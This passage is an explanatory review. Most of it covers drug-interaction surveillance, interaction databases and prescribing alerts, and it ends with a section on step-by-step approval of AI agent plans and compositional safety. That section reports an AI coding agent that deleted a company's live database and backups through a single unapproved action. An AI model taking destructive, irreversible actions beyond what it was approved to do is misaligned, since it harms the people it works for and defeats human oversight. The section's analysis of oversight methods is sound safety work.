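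David Juurlink and colleagues used this design in *Drug-Drug Interactions Among Elderly Patients Hospitalized for Drug Toxicity* (2003). They studied people aged 66 and over in Ontario between 1994 and 2000 and looked at prescriptions in the week before each hospital admission.

| Object drug | Cause of admission | Cases | Added drug | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glyburide, for diabetes | Low blood sugar | 909 | Co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic | 6.6 (4.5 to 9.7) |
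| Digoxin | Digoxin poisoning | 1,051 | Clarithromycin | 11.7 (7.5 to 18.2) |
| ACE inhibitor | High potassium | 523 | A diuretic that makes the body retain potassium | 20.3 (13.4 to 30.7) |

An infection could itself cause some of these admissions, for instance because sick people with diabetes eat less. The researchers therefore repeated each comparison using a drug with similar uses but no known interaction with the object drug. These drugs were amoxicillin, cefuroxime and the diuretic indapamide, and none of them raised the risk, which makes it much more likely that the interactions caused the harm. Doctors could have known about all three interactions beforehand, so the study is strong evidence that researchers can use records to measure a suspected interaction, but weaker evidence that they can use them to find a new one.

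The same design can leave more doubt when the groups being compared are less alike. *Use of proton pump inhibitors is associated with increased risk* (2024) applied it to the whole Danish population and found 28% higher odds of cardiac arrest outside hospital among users of proton pump inhibitors (PPIs) than among users of an older type of acid-suppressing drug. PPIs might cause that difference, or doctors might prefer them for patients in worse health.

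A cohort study instead starts with the drugs patients took and looks for harm. CIDRAP's *Study warns of pairing azithromycin with drugs that affect heart rhythm* (2020) describes one with more than 4.2 million patients who had received the antibiotics azithromycin or amoxicillin. Azithromycin carried no higher risk of cardiac events than amoxicillin overall. The risk was higher among patients who also took drugs that affect the heart's electrical activity, which the overall result alone would not have shown.

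Self-controlled studies compare different periods in the same person's life, as the Japanese study of diuretics and kidney injury did. Suppose a group of patients spent 2,000 months on warfarin alone, with 200 serious bleeds, and 200 months on warfarin plus an antibiotic, with 60 serious bleeds. The monthly rate was 0.1 on warfarin alone and 0.3 with the antibiotic, so the rate ratio is 3. Lasting differences between the patients cannot explain this, but the infections that led to the antibiotics might. The design works best for short courses of treatment and harms that appear quickly.

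Computers can repeat such a study for hundreds of drugs. Charles Leonard, Sean Hennessy and co-workers at the University of Pennsylvania have screened US insurance claims this way, for example to find medicines that might increase serious bleeding in people taking the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. This is more systematic than waiting for reports. But testing hundreds of drugs produces false alarms here too, so each result needs a closer look.

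In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that actively searches health records. That system, Sentinel, covers more than 100 million people. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's programs on it and return mostly summary counts, so they do not have to pool the records in one place. Sentinel can count the people who took a drug or combination, which AEMS cannot. For example, the FDA could count how many people on digoxin filled a prescription for clarithromycin, and how many of them were hospitalized within the next two weeks.

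Claims record that a patient collected a medicine, but not whether the patient took it. Like the British records, they usually miss medicines that people buy without a prescription. They also tend to lack detail on drugs given during a hospital stay, which would make the combination of ceftriaxone and lansoprazole hard to study.

### Testing the methods on known interactions

Researchers test a screening method against a reference set, which lists known interactions as well as drug combinations with no known link to a given adverse event. Kontsioti and colleagues built one of the largest. Each of their 10,286 positive examples consists of two drugs and an adverse event, and the drug pair had to appear in all three reference works they used, one British, one French and one American. For the 4,544 negative examples, they combined drugs and events at random and kept the combinations for which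 they found no link in the reference works or in a search of the medical literature.

They then ran three methods for detecting interactions on 9.2 million FDA reports from 2004 to 2018. They measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing would achieve 50%. Omega achieved 57%, a second method 50% and a third 42%. Methods for single drugs did better on a separate set of known side effects, at 58% to 75%.

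The median Omega score for the known interactions was −1.6, well below the zero needed for a signal, so Omega would have missed more than half of them.

The reference set may explain some of this. Some of the listed interactions are only predictions and may never have hurt anyone. Doctors who know about a dangerous pair avoid it or watch the patient closely, which leaves fewer injuries to report. Some of the negative examples could also be real interactions that nobody has discovered. Unknown interactions might be easier to detect than known ones, because doctors are not yet preventing them, or harder, because fewer people would think to report them. Nobody can directly measure how well a screen detects unknown interactions, but the result gives no reason to assume a pair is safe just because a screen of reports has not flagged it.

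### Harms that escape both reports and records

Every method has difficulty detecting harm from rarely used combinations. Suppose a serious event normally affects 1 in 1,000 people and a combination doubles that rate. Among 5,000 users, researchers would expect 10 cases instead of 5, and chance alone would produce 10 or more about 3% of the time. Among 500 users, they would expect 1 case instead of 0.5, which is too small a difference to detect. Combinations of three or more drugs often have even fewer users, and the standard form of Omega applies only to pairs of drugs.

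Harms that take years to appear are also harder to detect. A doctor may connect a faint with an antibiotic started that week, but is unlikely to connect kidney failure with two tablets the patient took together six years ago. Juurlink and his co-workers could look back just one week because the three harms they studied appear quickly. For slow harms, researchers need years of continuous records, and many Americans change insurers within that time. The patient's other medicines will also have changed several times, which makes it harder to tell which combination was responsible.

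Doctors most easily miss a harm that looks like the illness they are treating. When a 39-year-old woman with allergies fainted, it was unusual enough that her doctors looked for a cause and found terfenadine. They would have less reason to suspect a drug if a frail 80-year-old man with pneumonia had a cardiac arrest. In the Ontario hospitals, one in ten patients on ceftriaxone and a PPI other than lansoprazole died. If lansoprazole caused one more death per hundred patients, no doctor would notice it while treating them, and few would send a report. Researchers could find the extra deaths in records, but only by separating them from the effects of the pneumonia. A randomised trial would do this far more reliably, and should be feasible because hospitals already use both lansoprazole and its alternatives.

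## Interaction databases and prescribing alerts

Most doctors don't have time to read interaction studies or the FDA's quarterly lists of signals, so they rely on databases whose editors collect the evidence on drug pairs, and on prescribing software that looks up each pair and displays a warning.

### How an interaction enters a database

Editors of interaction databases draw on drug labels, clinical studies, published case reports and knowledge of how drugs work. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the editors of Lexi-Interact, part of the subscription service Lexicomp, continually review new approvals, label changes and the medical literature. Editors then grade the severity of each interaction. Some also grade the evidence, and most entries include advice, such as monitoring the patient or avoiding the combination.

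The British National Formulary (BNF), the standard prescribing reference in the UK, calls an interaction severe if it could threaten life or do permanent harm. Its evidence grades are "study", "anecdotal" (one or a few case reports) and "theoretical" (a prediction). *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compares these definitions with those of Micromedex, a commercial American database. The BNF's "study" grade can rest on studies of a different drug with the same mechanism, so a pair of drugs can receive it even if no one has tested that pair. Micromedex also has a "theoretical" grade, but in Micromedex this means the documentation strongly suggests an interaction. Only 8.7% of Micromedex's pairs have its top grade, which requires controlled studies.

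Lexicomp grades interactions by what the doctor should do. Its scale runs from A (no known interaction) through C (monitor) and D (consider changing the treatment) to X (avoid), according to *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility*.

Databases grow quickly when editors infer interactions from mechanism. If editors know of 40 drugs that strongly block the enzyme CYP3A4 and 100 that depend on it, they can enter 4,000 pairs based on 140 studies. Regulators make the same inference from index drugs, but it doesn't show how many patients each pair would injure.

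Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may also list too many interactions because they fear legal action over one they left out. Publishers have less to fear from including a doubtful pair, since few patients would sue over an unnecessary warning.

### How far the databases agree

Hospitals mostly buy their interaction data from commercial suppliers such as First Databank, Micromedex, Multum and Lexicomp. Free collections include the BNF, the French medicines agency's Thesaurus and the website Drugs.com. Researchers often use DrugBank. Specialist collections cover one disease, such as HIV, or one harm, such as a long QT interval. *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years*, a Danish study, combined 15 collections and got 2.56 million different drug pairs, with little overlap between the sources.

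Several studies each compared three databases. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, compared three American products, and Kontsioti and colleagues compared two free European references with Micromedex. Others looked at particular drugs or patients. Coumau and colleagues chose six anticoagulants sold in Switzerland. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* checked the medicines of people with that disease.

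| Study | Databases | Interactions found in total | Share in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | First Databank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million | 5% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 6% |
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 9% |
| Coumau and colleagues | Lexi-Interact, Pharmavista, MediQ | 2,496 | 13% |
| *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 19% |

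Some of this disagreement is harmless. Micromedex covers nearly twice as many ingredients as the BNF, including drugs not sold in Britain. When Kontsioti and colleagues counted only the drugs that all three databases cover, the shared proportion rose from 6% to 16%. Fung and colleagues counted specific products, so one disputed pair of ingredients can be counted as many disputed pairs of products.

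Editors also disagree about severity. In the multiple sclerosis study, Stockley's rated 37% of its interactions as severe, compared with 0.9% for MediQ. Shareef and colleagues found that Micromedex rated the interaction between the anticoagulant apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac as major, Drugs.com rated it as moderate and Lexicomp rated it as minor. The 2019 Thesaurus put tramadol with the antidepressant paroxetine in its lowest category, while the BNF rated the combination as severe. It can cause serotonin syndrome in the same way as tramadol with fluoxetine. A year later, the French agency raised its rating to "not recommended".

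Databases agree more on the most dangerous pairs. Coumau and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.13 for all risk ratings but 0.40 for high-risk interactions. Fung and colleagues found that their three commercial databases covered at least 99.8% of the alerts on a US government list of high-priority interactions.

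Open collections may be less complete. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* checked DrugBank and NDF-RT, a US government drug terminology, against a reference list of 360 interactions. DrugBank contained 211 of them and NDF-RT 207. Both may have improved since then, but programs that learn from such a collection will treat missing interactions as safe drug pairs.

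### From the prescribing screen to the decision

When a doctor orders clarithromycin for the earlier patient on simvastatin, who now has a chest infection, the software identifies the drug's active ingredient and pairs it with each medicine on the patient's record. If there are eight, it makes eight look-ups. It then drops any interactions below a severity threshold that the hospital or software company has chosen, and displays the rest.

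A passive alert appears at the side of the screen and needs no response. An interruptive alert stops the doctor from continuing until they cancel the order or override the warning, often by picking a reason from a list. A hard stop blocks the order altogether, or until someone such as a pharmacist releases it.

The software can only check medicines on the record, so it would miss ibuprofen bought at a supermarket. Most checkers also compare medicines only in pairs. If a patient takes a diuretic, an ACE inhibitor and ibuprofen, the doctor might see three separate warnings of moderate severity but none about the combination of all three. The repaglinide study showed why checking pairs may not be enough.

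The choice of database strongly affects how often alerts interrupt a doctor. Fung and colleagues ran the three American products on the same set of prescriptions. Per 1,000 prescriptions, First Databank would have produced 25 alerts, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. A doctor who writes 40 prescriptions a day would see about one alert a day with First Databank and about six with Micromedex.

### Justified and dangerous overrides

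Doctors override most interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, combined earlier studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common stated reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did so, they followed the database's advice in about 60% of overrides. But they may have chosen these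 reasons only because they were the quickest to click.

Reviewers have to read patients' records to judge whether an override was appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for American primary care practices whose software already left out many unimportant alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure (28.5% of these overrides), serotonin syndrome (21.5%) and damage to the heart (16.5%).

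*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review, found that between 0% and 95% of overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate, depending on the study. Hospitals display different alerts, and reviewers may disagree about whether an override was appropriate if the doctor promised to monitor the patient but never ordered the blood test.

Even a bad override usually causes no injury. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) examined 43 overridden alerts about contraindicated drug pairs and found no resulting harm. With so small a sample, however, the true injury rate could still be as high as 7%.

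### Why doctors stop reading alerts

Ray and Wilson (2026) define alert fatigue as dismissing alerts because there are too many or because they are irrelevant. They found that researchers rarely specify how to tell whether a doctor has it. A high override rate is not enough evidence of it, because a doctor who carefully considers 100 poor alerts should override nearly all of them.

Suppose 2 in every 100 alerts matter. A doctor who overrides every alert without reading it makes the right decision 98 times. Another doctor reads every alert and correctly judges 90% of those that matter and 90% of those that don't. On average, this doctor catches 1.8 of the 2 important alerts but needlessly changes 9.8 prescriptions, and so makes only 90 correct decisions, fewer than the doctor who read none of the alerts.

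The error count is misleading because some errors do more harm than others. The careless doctor's two errors might be a fatal bleed and a dangerous heart rhythm, while most of the careful doctor's are second-best prescriptions. But the careful doctor spends 25 minutes on the 100 alerts, if each takes 15 seconds, and seldom learns that a patient has avoided an injury, while the careless doctor may go months without seeing any consequence.

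Now suppose editors remove 80 of the 98 unimportant alerts. Two of the remaining 20 matter, so reading them all takes five minutes, and a prescriber who overrides them all is wrong one time in ten. But if the editors also remove one of the two important alerts by mistake, they lose half the benefit.

### A trial of a near-mandatory stop

Hospitals can also make important alerts harder to override. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of this approach that began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. The alerts concerned taking warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (co-trimoxazole), which greatly increases the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin.

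The researchers randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly junior doctors. For half of them, the software blocked any order that would put a patient on both drugs. They saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could get round the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that affects people with weak immune systems. The control group got the hospital's usual safeguard, a phone call from a pharmacist.

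The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when a control clinician would have triggered one. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily weakened, though a difference remained at the end.

The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because treatment was delayed or missed for four patients. One got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection did not get it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The reviewers could not trace any infection or blood clot to the delays, but the board considered the risk too serious to continue. It had originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert.

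The alerts in the intervention group involved 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had treatment delayed or missed. If the alert kept 23 of the 52 from taking the combination, and 2% of those 23 would otherwise have had a serious bleed, it would have prevented about half a bleed. With a bleeding risk of 20%, it would have prevented between four and five. Strom and Schinnar write that the trial cannot show whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who took both drugs to see how many bled.

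### Shorter lists and better-targeted alerts

In 2012, Shobha Phansalkar and co-workers published *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records*, which lists 15 interactions that an expert panel decided every prescribing system should warn about. A companion list contains 33 interactions for which alerts need not interrupt the doctor. Short lists reduce the number of alerts, but doctors in some hospital systems have overridden between 57% and 83% of the high-priority alerts that required a response.

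Other hospitals keep a longer list but interrupt doctors in proportion to the danger. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital with three levels of alert for all kinds of prescribing problems. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The hospital issued 15 times as many reminders as mandatory alerts, yet the reminders stopped less than a sixth as many prescriptions. The levels covered different problems, so the gap is not due only to how the alerts were worded or whether they blocked the prescription.

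Many alerts are accurate but do not apply to the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found this even in a system that a hospital had customised. For instance, a warning about high potassium is less useful if yesterday's blood test was normal and another is due tomorrow. Software could hide the alert or make it more prominent depending on the patient's test results.

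Trials of more specific alerts have had mixed results. Jon Duke and co-workers (2013), in *Adherence to drug-drug interaction alerts in high-risk patients*, added patients' laboratory results to alerts about high potassium. Doctors followed roughly one alert in six, with or without the results. Tinka Bakker and co-workers (2024) had more success in a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, where they turned off interaction alerts that had little relevance to those units. After adjustment, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Tailoring alerts to the type of ward, as this trial did, is much easier than tailoring them to each patient's results.

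Neither result shows that fewer patients were injured. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, looked for studies up to the end of 2024 that compared interaction alerts with similar care without them. They found only eight, seven of them randomised, with a total of 43,413 patients. Alerts changed prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). For the injuries the alerts were meant to prevent, the odds ratio was 0.86, and its confidence interval (0.56 to 1.34) is compatible with either a worthwhile reduction or a moderate increase.

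Deaths were slightly more common with alerts (0.14% against 0.07%), but so few patients died that this could easily be chance. Alerts may well prevent some injuries, because a few drug pairs are very dangerous and some doctors change their orders. Trials have not been able to measure how many injuries alerts prevent, because the trials were too small and most of the drug pairs in overridden alerts rarely cause harm.

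### Predicting interactions by machine

Databases can only include interactions that somebody has observed or worked out from a mechanism. Computer scientists have tried to predict others by training programs on pairs of drugs already known to interact. Marinka Zitnik, Monica Agrawal and Jure Leskovec (2018) introduced the best-known early program, Decagon, in *Modeling polypharmacy side effects with graph convolutional networks*.

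Decagon represents medicine as a network of 645 drugs and about 19,000 proteins. Some links join proteins that bind to each other, and others join drugs to the proteins they act on. A third kind joins two drugs that have a reported side effect when people take them together, with a separate type of link for each of 964 side effects. The program turns each drug into a list of numbers, z, by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours in the network. It then estimates the probability that drugs i and j have side effect r as

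p = σ(zᵢᵀ Dᵣ R Dᵣ zⱼ)

where R is a table of weights that describes how drugs combine in general, Dᵣ adjusts those weights for the particular side effect, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all these numbers until the known links get high probabilities.

Decagon scored a reported side effect above an unreported one 87% of the time when tested on links hidden during training. But its drug-pair links came from TWOSIDES, whose statistical signals are mostly unconfirmed. If only 30% of those links were real harms and a program reproduced them all, 70% of its warnings would still be wrong. For example, heart drugs often appear in reports of breathlessness because heart disease causes breathlessness, and a program can learn that association as if it were an interaction.

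The choice of test links also inflated the score. Decagon's developers hid links at random from a dataset of about 4.6 million links among 63,000 drug pairs, or roughly 73 side effects per pair. When the program predicted whether a pair caused nausea, its training data usually included dozens of that pair's other side effects.

Hiding whole pairs is a harder test, but it still allows shortcuts. If one drug interacts with 90% of all others and another with 10%, a program that always predicts an interaction for the first and none for the second will be right 90% of the time on their hidden pairs, without any knowledge of pharmacology. It can't use this shortcut for a newly approved drug, because it has no record of how often that drug interacts with others. Researchers can test how well a program handles new drugs by hiding every interaction of certain drugs, so that one or both drugs in a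 pair are new to the program.

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the test harder still in *Benchmarking drug–drug interaction prediction methods* by using drugs unlike those in the training data, as new medicines often are. Most of the ten methods they tested, including graph models, became substantially less accurate. Methods that used language models or written descriptions of the drugs lost less accuracy. This makes sense because a new drug usually has a written description, including its targets and the enzymes that break it down, before anyone has recorded an interaction.

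However, a language model's training text may include the label of a drug that the benchmark treats as unseen, so the model could be repeating the interaction from the label instead of predicting it. A fair test would use drugs that became public after the model's training ended.

In *LLMs for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis (2025) tested 18 language models on data from DrugBank. After further training on the task, Phi-3.5, a small model, detected 97.8% of the interactions and classified 91.9% of all pairs correctly. Half of the test pairs interacted, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the pairs that did not. If a hospital used it to screen 10,000 pairs, of which 5% interact, it would find 489 of the 500 real interactions and raise 1,330 false alarms, so only 27% of its warnings would be correct. Newer models may do better.

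Huang and colleagues describe growing use of graph models and language processing in prescribing software, and call for models whose reasoning people can interpret. If a prediction names the enzyme involved, a pharmacologist could check it and perhaps test it in the laboratory. Given the error rates above, that is a better use for the predictions than showing them to doctors on screen.

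## AI plans whose steps are approved one at a time

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching files, running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. Some tasks take hundreds of actions, and people may be unable to judge whether a very capable agent's whole plan is wise, though they might still be able to judge each step. Step-by-step approval means approving a plan by judging each step separately, much as regulators do with medicines.

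*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a reason to think that approving an AI's plan one step at a time could work. People can often recognise good work that they would not have thought of themselves. A software developer, for example, may see at once that a proposed test covers an important unusual case. But a reviewer who judges a plan by its steps also has to notice when step 12 removes something that step 70 relies on.

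### Two reasonable steps that lose a database

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new system. Step 1 of the agent's plan deletes old backups to free disk space. The reviewer approves it because the live database still holds all the records. Step 2 overwrites the live database with converted records. The reviewer approves this too, because the company can restore a backup if the conversion goes wrong. Each approval relies on a copy of the records that the other step removes, so a failed conversion would leave the company without an intact copy.

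Each step would be reasonable on its own. The order also matters. If the agent converted the database first and deleted the old backups only after someone had checked the result, the company would have a good copy of its records throughout.

Suppose that 2% of conversions go wrong and 1% of backups are unusable. The plan has already deleted the backups, so the chance of losing the records is 2%. A reviewer might multiply the two rates and estimate 1 in 5,000, a hundredth of the real chance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in other industries, where organisations multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignore the result because it is so low. The paper also points out that accidents can happen when no component fails. For instance, the conversion could work as designed and the company could still lose information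 because the new system had no field for customers' special requests.

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. A three-month-old copy survived, and the company rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

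This was a single action that nobody had approved, so it does not show step-by-step approval failing. The published account comes mostly from the company's founder. But the agent later said it had assumed the volume belonged only to a test environment, and a human reviewer could easily have made the same mistake, because deleting a test volume sounds harmless to anyone who does not know what else is on it.

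A reviewer could look for such problems by comparing steps with one another. A 100-step plan has 4,950 pairs of steps and 161,700 triples. At a minute each, checking the pairs would take about 83 hours and checking the triples about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

### When safe parts make a safe whole

A property is compositional if the whole must have it whenever every part does. For example, if no step of a plan sends an email, the plan sends no email. Safety is sometimes compositional, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a simple condition under which it is.

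Spera describes a system by a set of capabilities, meaning things it has or can do, and a list of rules. Each rule has one or more preconditions and an effect, which becomes available once all the preconditions are present. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the set we get by applying the rules to A until they add nothing new. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden.

Suppose every rule has just one precondition, and A and B are both safe. Anything in the closure of the combined set either was there at the start or followed from one earlier item, which itself was there at the start or followed from one earlier item, and so on. Every chain therefore leads back to a single starting item. That item belongs to A or to B, so the whole chain could have run from that set alone. This means that

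cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

Neither closure on the right contains anything forbidden, so the combined set is safe too.

One rule with two preconditions is enough to break this. Let u₁ and u₂ together produce f, which is forbidden. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each set is safe alone but unsafe in combination with the other. In the backup example, u₁ is "the old backups are gone", u₂ is "the live database has been overwritten", and f is "the company may have no good copy". The example of the drug with two routes of removal follows the same pattern, since the drug's level became dangerous only when other medicines blocked both routes.

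Checking every pair would still miss some harms, even if no rule had more than two preconditions. Suppose a and b together produce c, which is harmless, and c and d together produce f, which is harmful. A plan that supplies a, b and d leads to f, although every pair of them is safe.

Spera writes that this is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have known of the effect since at least the 1970s, and computer security specialists have long studied how attackers combine permissions that are harmless separately. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI agents. He works for Minerva CQ and reports that a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. This is a reason to want independent confirmation of the paper's measurements, though it doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can check in a few lines.

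Spera measured how often agents' tasks contain rules with several preconditions. At least one such rule appeared in 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public collections (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. In the first collection, a program inferred the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of that collection's sample by hand. Spera plans to repeat the analysis on two more collections.

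The 42.6% figure measures dependency, not danger. In Spera's example, an agent planning a trip to Paris can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel, a harmless rule with two preconditions. Spera states that the results do not show that any safety incident took place. Counts of potential drug interactions likewise do not show whether any patient was harmed.

In Spera's framework, a computer given a complete list of the rules can find the closure of an entire plan in time roughly proportional to the length of the list, without checking 161,700 triples. The difficulty is knowing the rules, since a reviewer who did not know that a volume held both live data and backups would leave that rule out.

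The framework also leaves out protective steps, since it treats any part of a safe set as safe. A plan that makes a fresh backup before overwriting a database may become unsafe if someone deletes the backup step to save time. Medicines can protect in this way too, as when a laxative prevents the constipation an opioid can cause.

### Why a list of approved agents is not enough

The same problem arises with whole agents. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe a "sender" that only sends its partner a number, and a "receiver" that does something dangerous if it gets one particular number and otherwise stops. Each is harmless alone, and the pair is dangerous only if the sender sends that particular number.

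Suppose a regulator wants a list of agents where two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on it. But the list then also approves sender 1 with receiver 1, which is a dangerous pair, so no such list can exist.

A stricter list could still guarantee safety. If the regulator refused all the receivers, every remaining pair would be safe, but some harmless pairs would also be banned. Taking mibefradil off the market had a similar effect, because it ended the drug's safe combinations along with the dangerous ones.

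Franco and Gershenson also prove that a checker can settle the question by examining the whole system, provided the agents have limited memory, behave predictably and take only actions that the checker can recognise as dangerous or not. Such a system must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a full simulation would reveal any dangerous action.

The simulation may take far too long. By their formula, an agent that remembers ten entries, each a number from 0 to 7, has up to 10 billion possible states, and two such agents together have up to 10²⁰. A computer that checks a billion states a second would need ten seconds for one agent and about 3,000 years for two. These are worst cases for agents that respond to each other. A fixed list of steps is usually much easier to examine.

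### Checking assumptions between steps

Reviewers can rely on checks of individual steps if each step has a contract that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and Spera cites work by Cliff Jones from 1983 as an early example.

For the migration, the contract could require another good copy of the records to exist before the agent deletes or overwrites any copy. Software checks this on the actual system just before each step. Step 1 passes because the live database is intact, but step 2 fails because no backup is left. The agent stops, and the company still has its records.

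We can prove that such contracts protect the whole plan. Suppose at least one good copy of the records exists at the start, and every step that begins with a good copy also ends with one. Then a good copy exists after step 1, so one also exists after step 2, and so on up to step 100. Reviewers have to check 100 steps against this one condition, instead of comparing 4,950 pairs of steps.

In the original example, the reviewer judged both steps by the state of the system before the plan began. A reviewer who looked for the backups after step 1 had finished would have refused step 2. Approving a plan's steps as it runs is therefore safer than approving them all at the start, as long as the reviewer checks the current state of the system as well as the description of the next step.

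Contracts enforce only the requirements written into them. A contract that required a backup, but not on a separate volume, would not have protected PocketOS. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies weaknesses at every stage of this approach. The written requirements may be wrong, and the formal model of the system may be inaccurate. Blocking one unsafe action may also leave the whole task in an unsafe state. For example, if the software stopped the migration after the agent had shut down the old booking system, customers might have no working system.

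*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to deal with that last problem by checking the whole plan first. The agent writes a structured plan, and software checks it against a set of rules before the agent uses any tool. The software then holds the agent to the verified plan, and the plan also guides the agent when the software blocks an action. Across several benchmarks, the agent completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives and never broke the rules. This suggests that safety checks don't have to make agents less useful, though the result covers only the rules that people had written for those tests.

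### Budgets for harms that add up

Local checks also suffice when harms add up. If step i can do at most hᵢ of harm, whatever the other steps do, the whole plan can do at most h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₀₀. For example, a hundred payments of up to £10 each cannot cost more than £1,000.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, applies this idea to personal data. A hospital might add random noise to the number of its patients with a certain disease before publishing it, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person was counted. The method has a privacy loss of ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the result reveals very little about any one person.

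If the hospital publishes a second result with fresh noise, the two factors multiply:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The privacy losses therefore add up. With a total budget of 1, the hospital can publish ten results with a loss of 0.1 each. Its staff can approve each result by checking its ε against the remaining budget. They do not have to imagine how someone might combine the results, because the guarantee covers every way of combining them. It also holds when later questions depend on earlier answers.

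Everyone who publishes results from the same records has to share one budget. If two departments each use a budget of 1, the total is 2, and the maximum factor rises from about 2.7 to 7.4.

Few other harms have an upper limit that holds whatever else happens. A reviewer could give the overwriting step a low risk score because backups exist, but the score would be wrong as soon as another step deleted the backups. Cerivastatin taken with a fibrate caused severe muscle damage roughly 100 times as often as adding the two drugs' separate risks would predict, so a reviewer who checked that sum against a limit on total risk would have approved the combination.

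### Contraindications for AI components

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI models come with safety application conditions, a counterpart to a medicine's contraindications. The developer would state the assumptions under which its safety claim holds, and what anyone who builds the model into a larger system must do to keep that claim true. Makers of components for industrial control systems, cars and railways already provide such conditions under the standards IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50129.

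The idea also fits with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires a safety case to specify the conditions under which its argument is valid.

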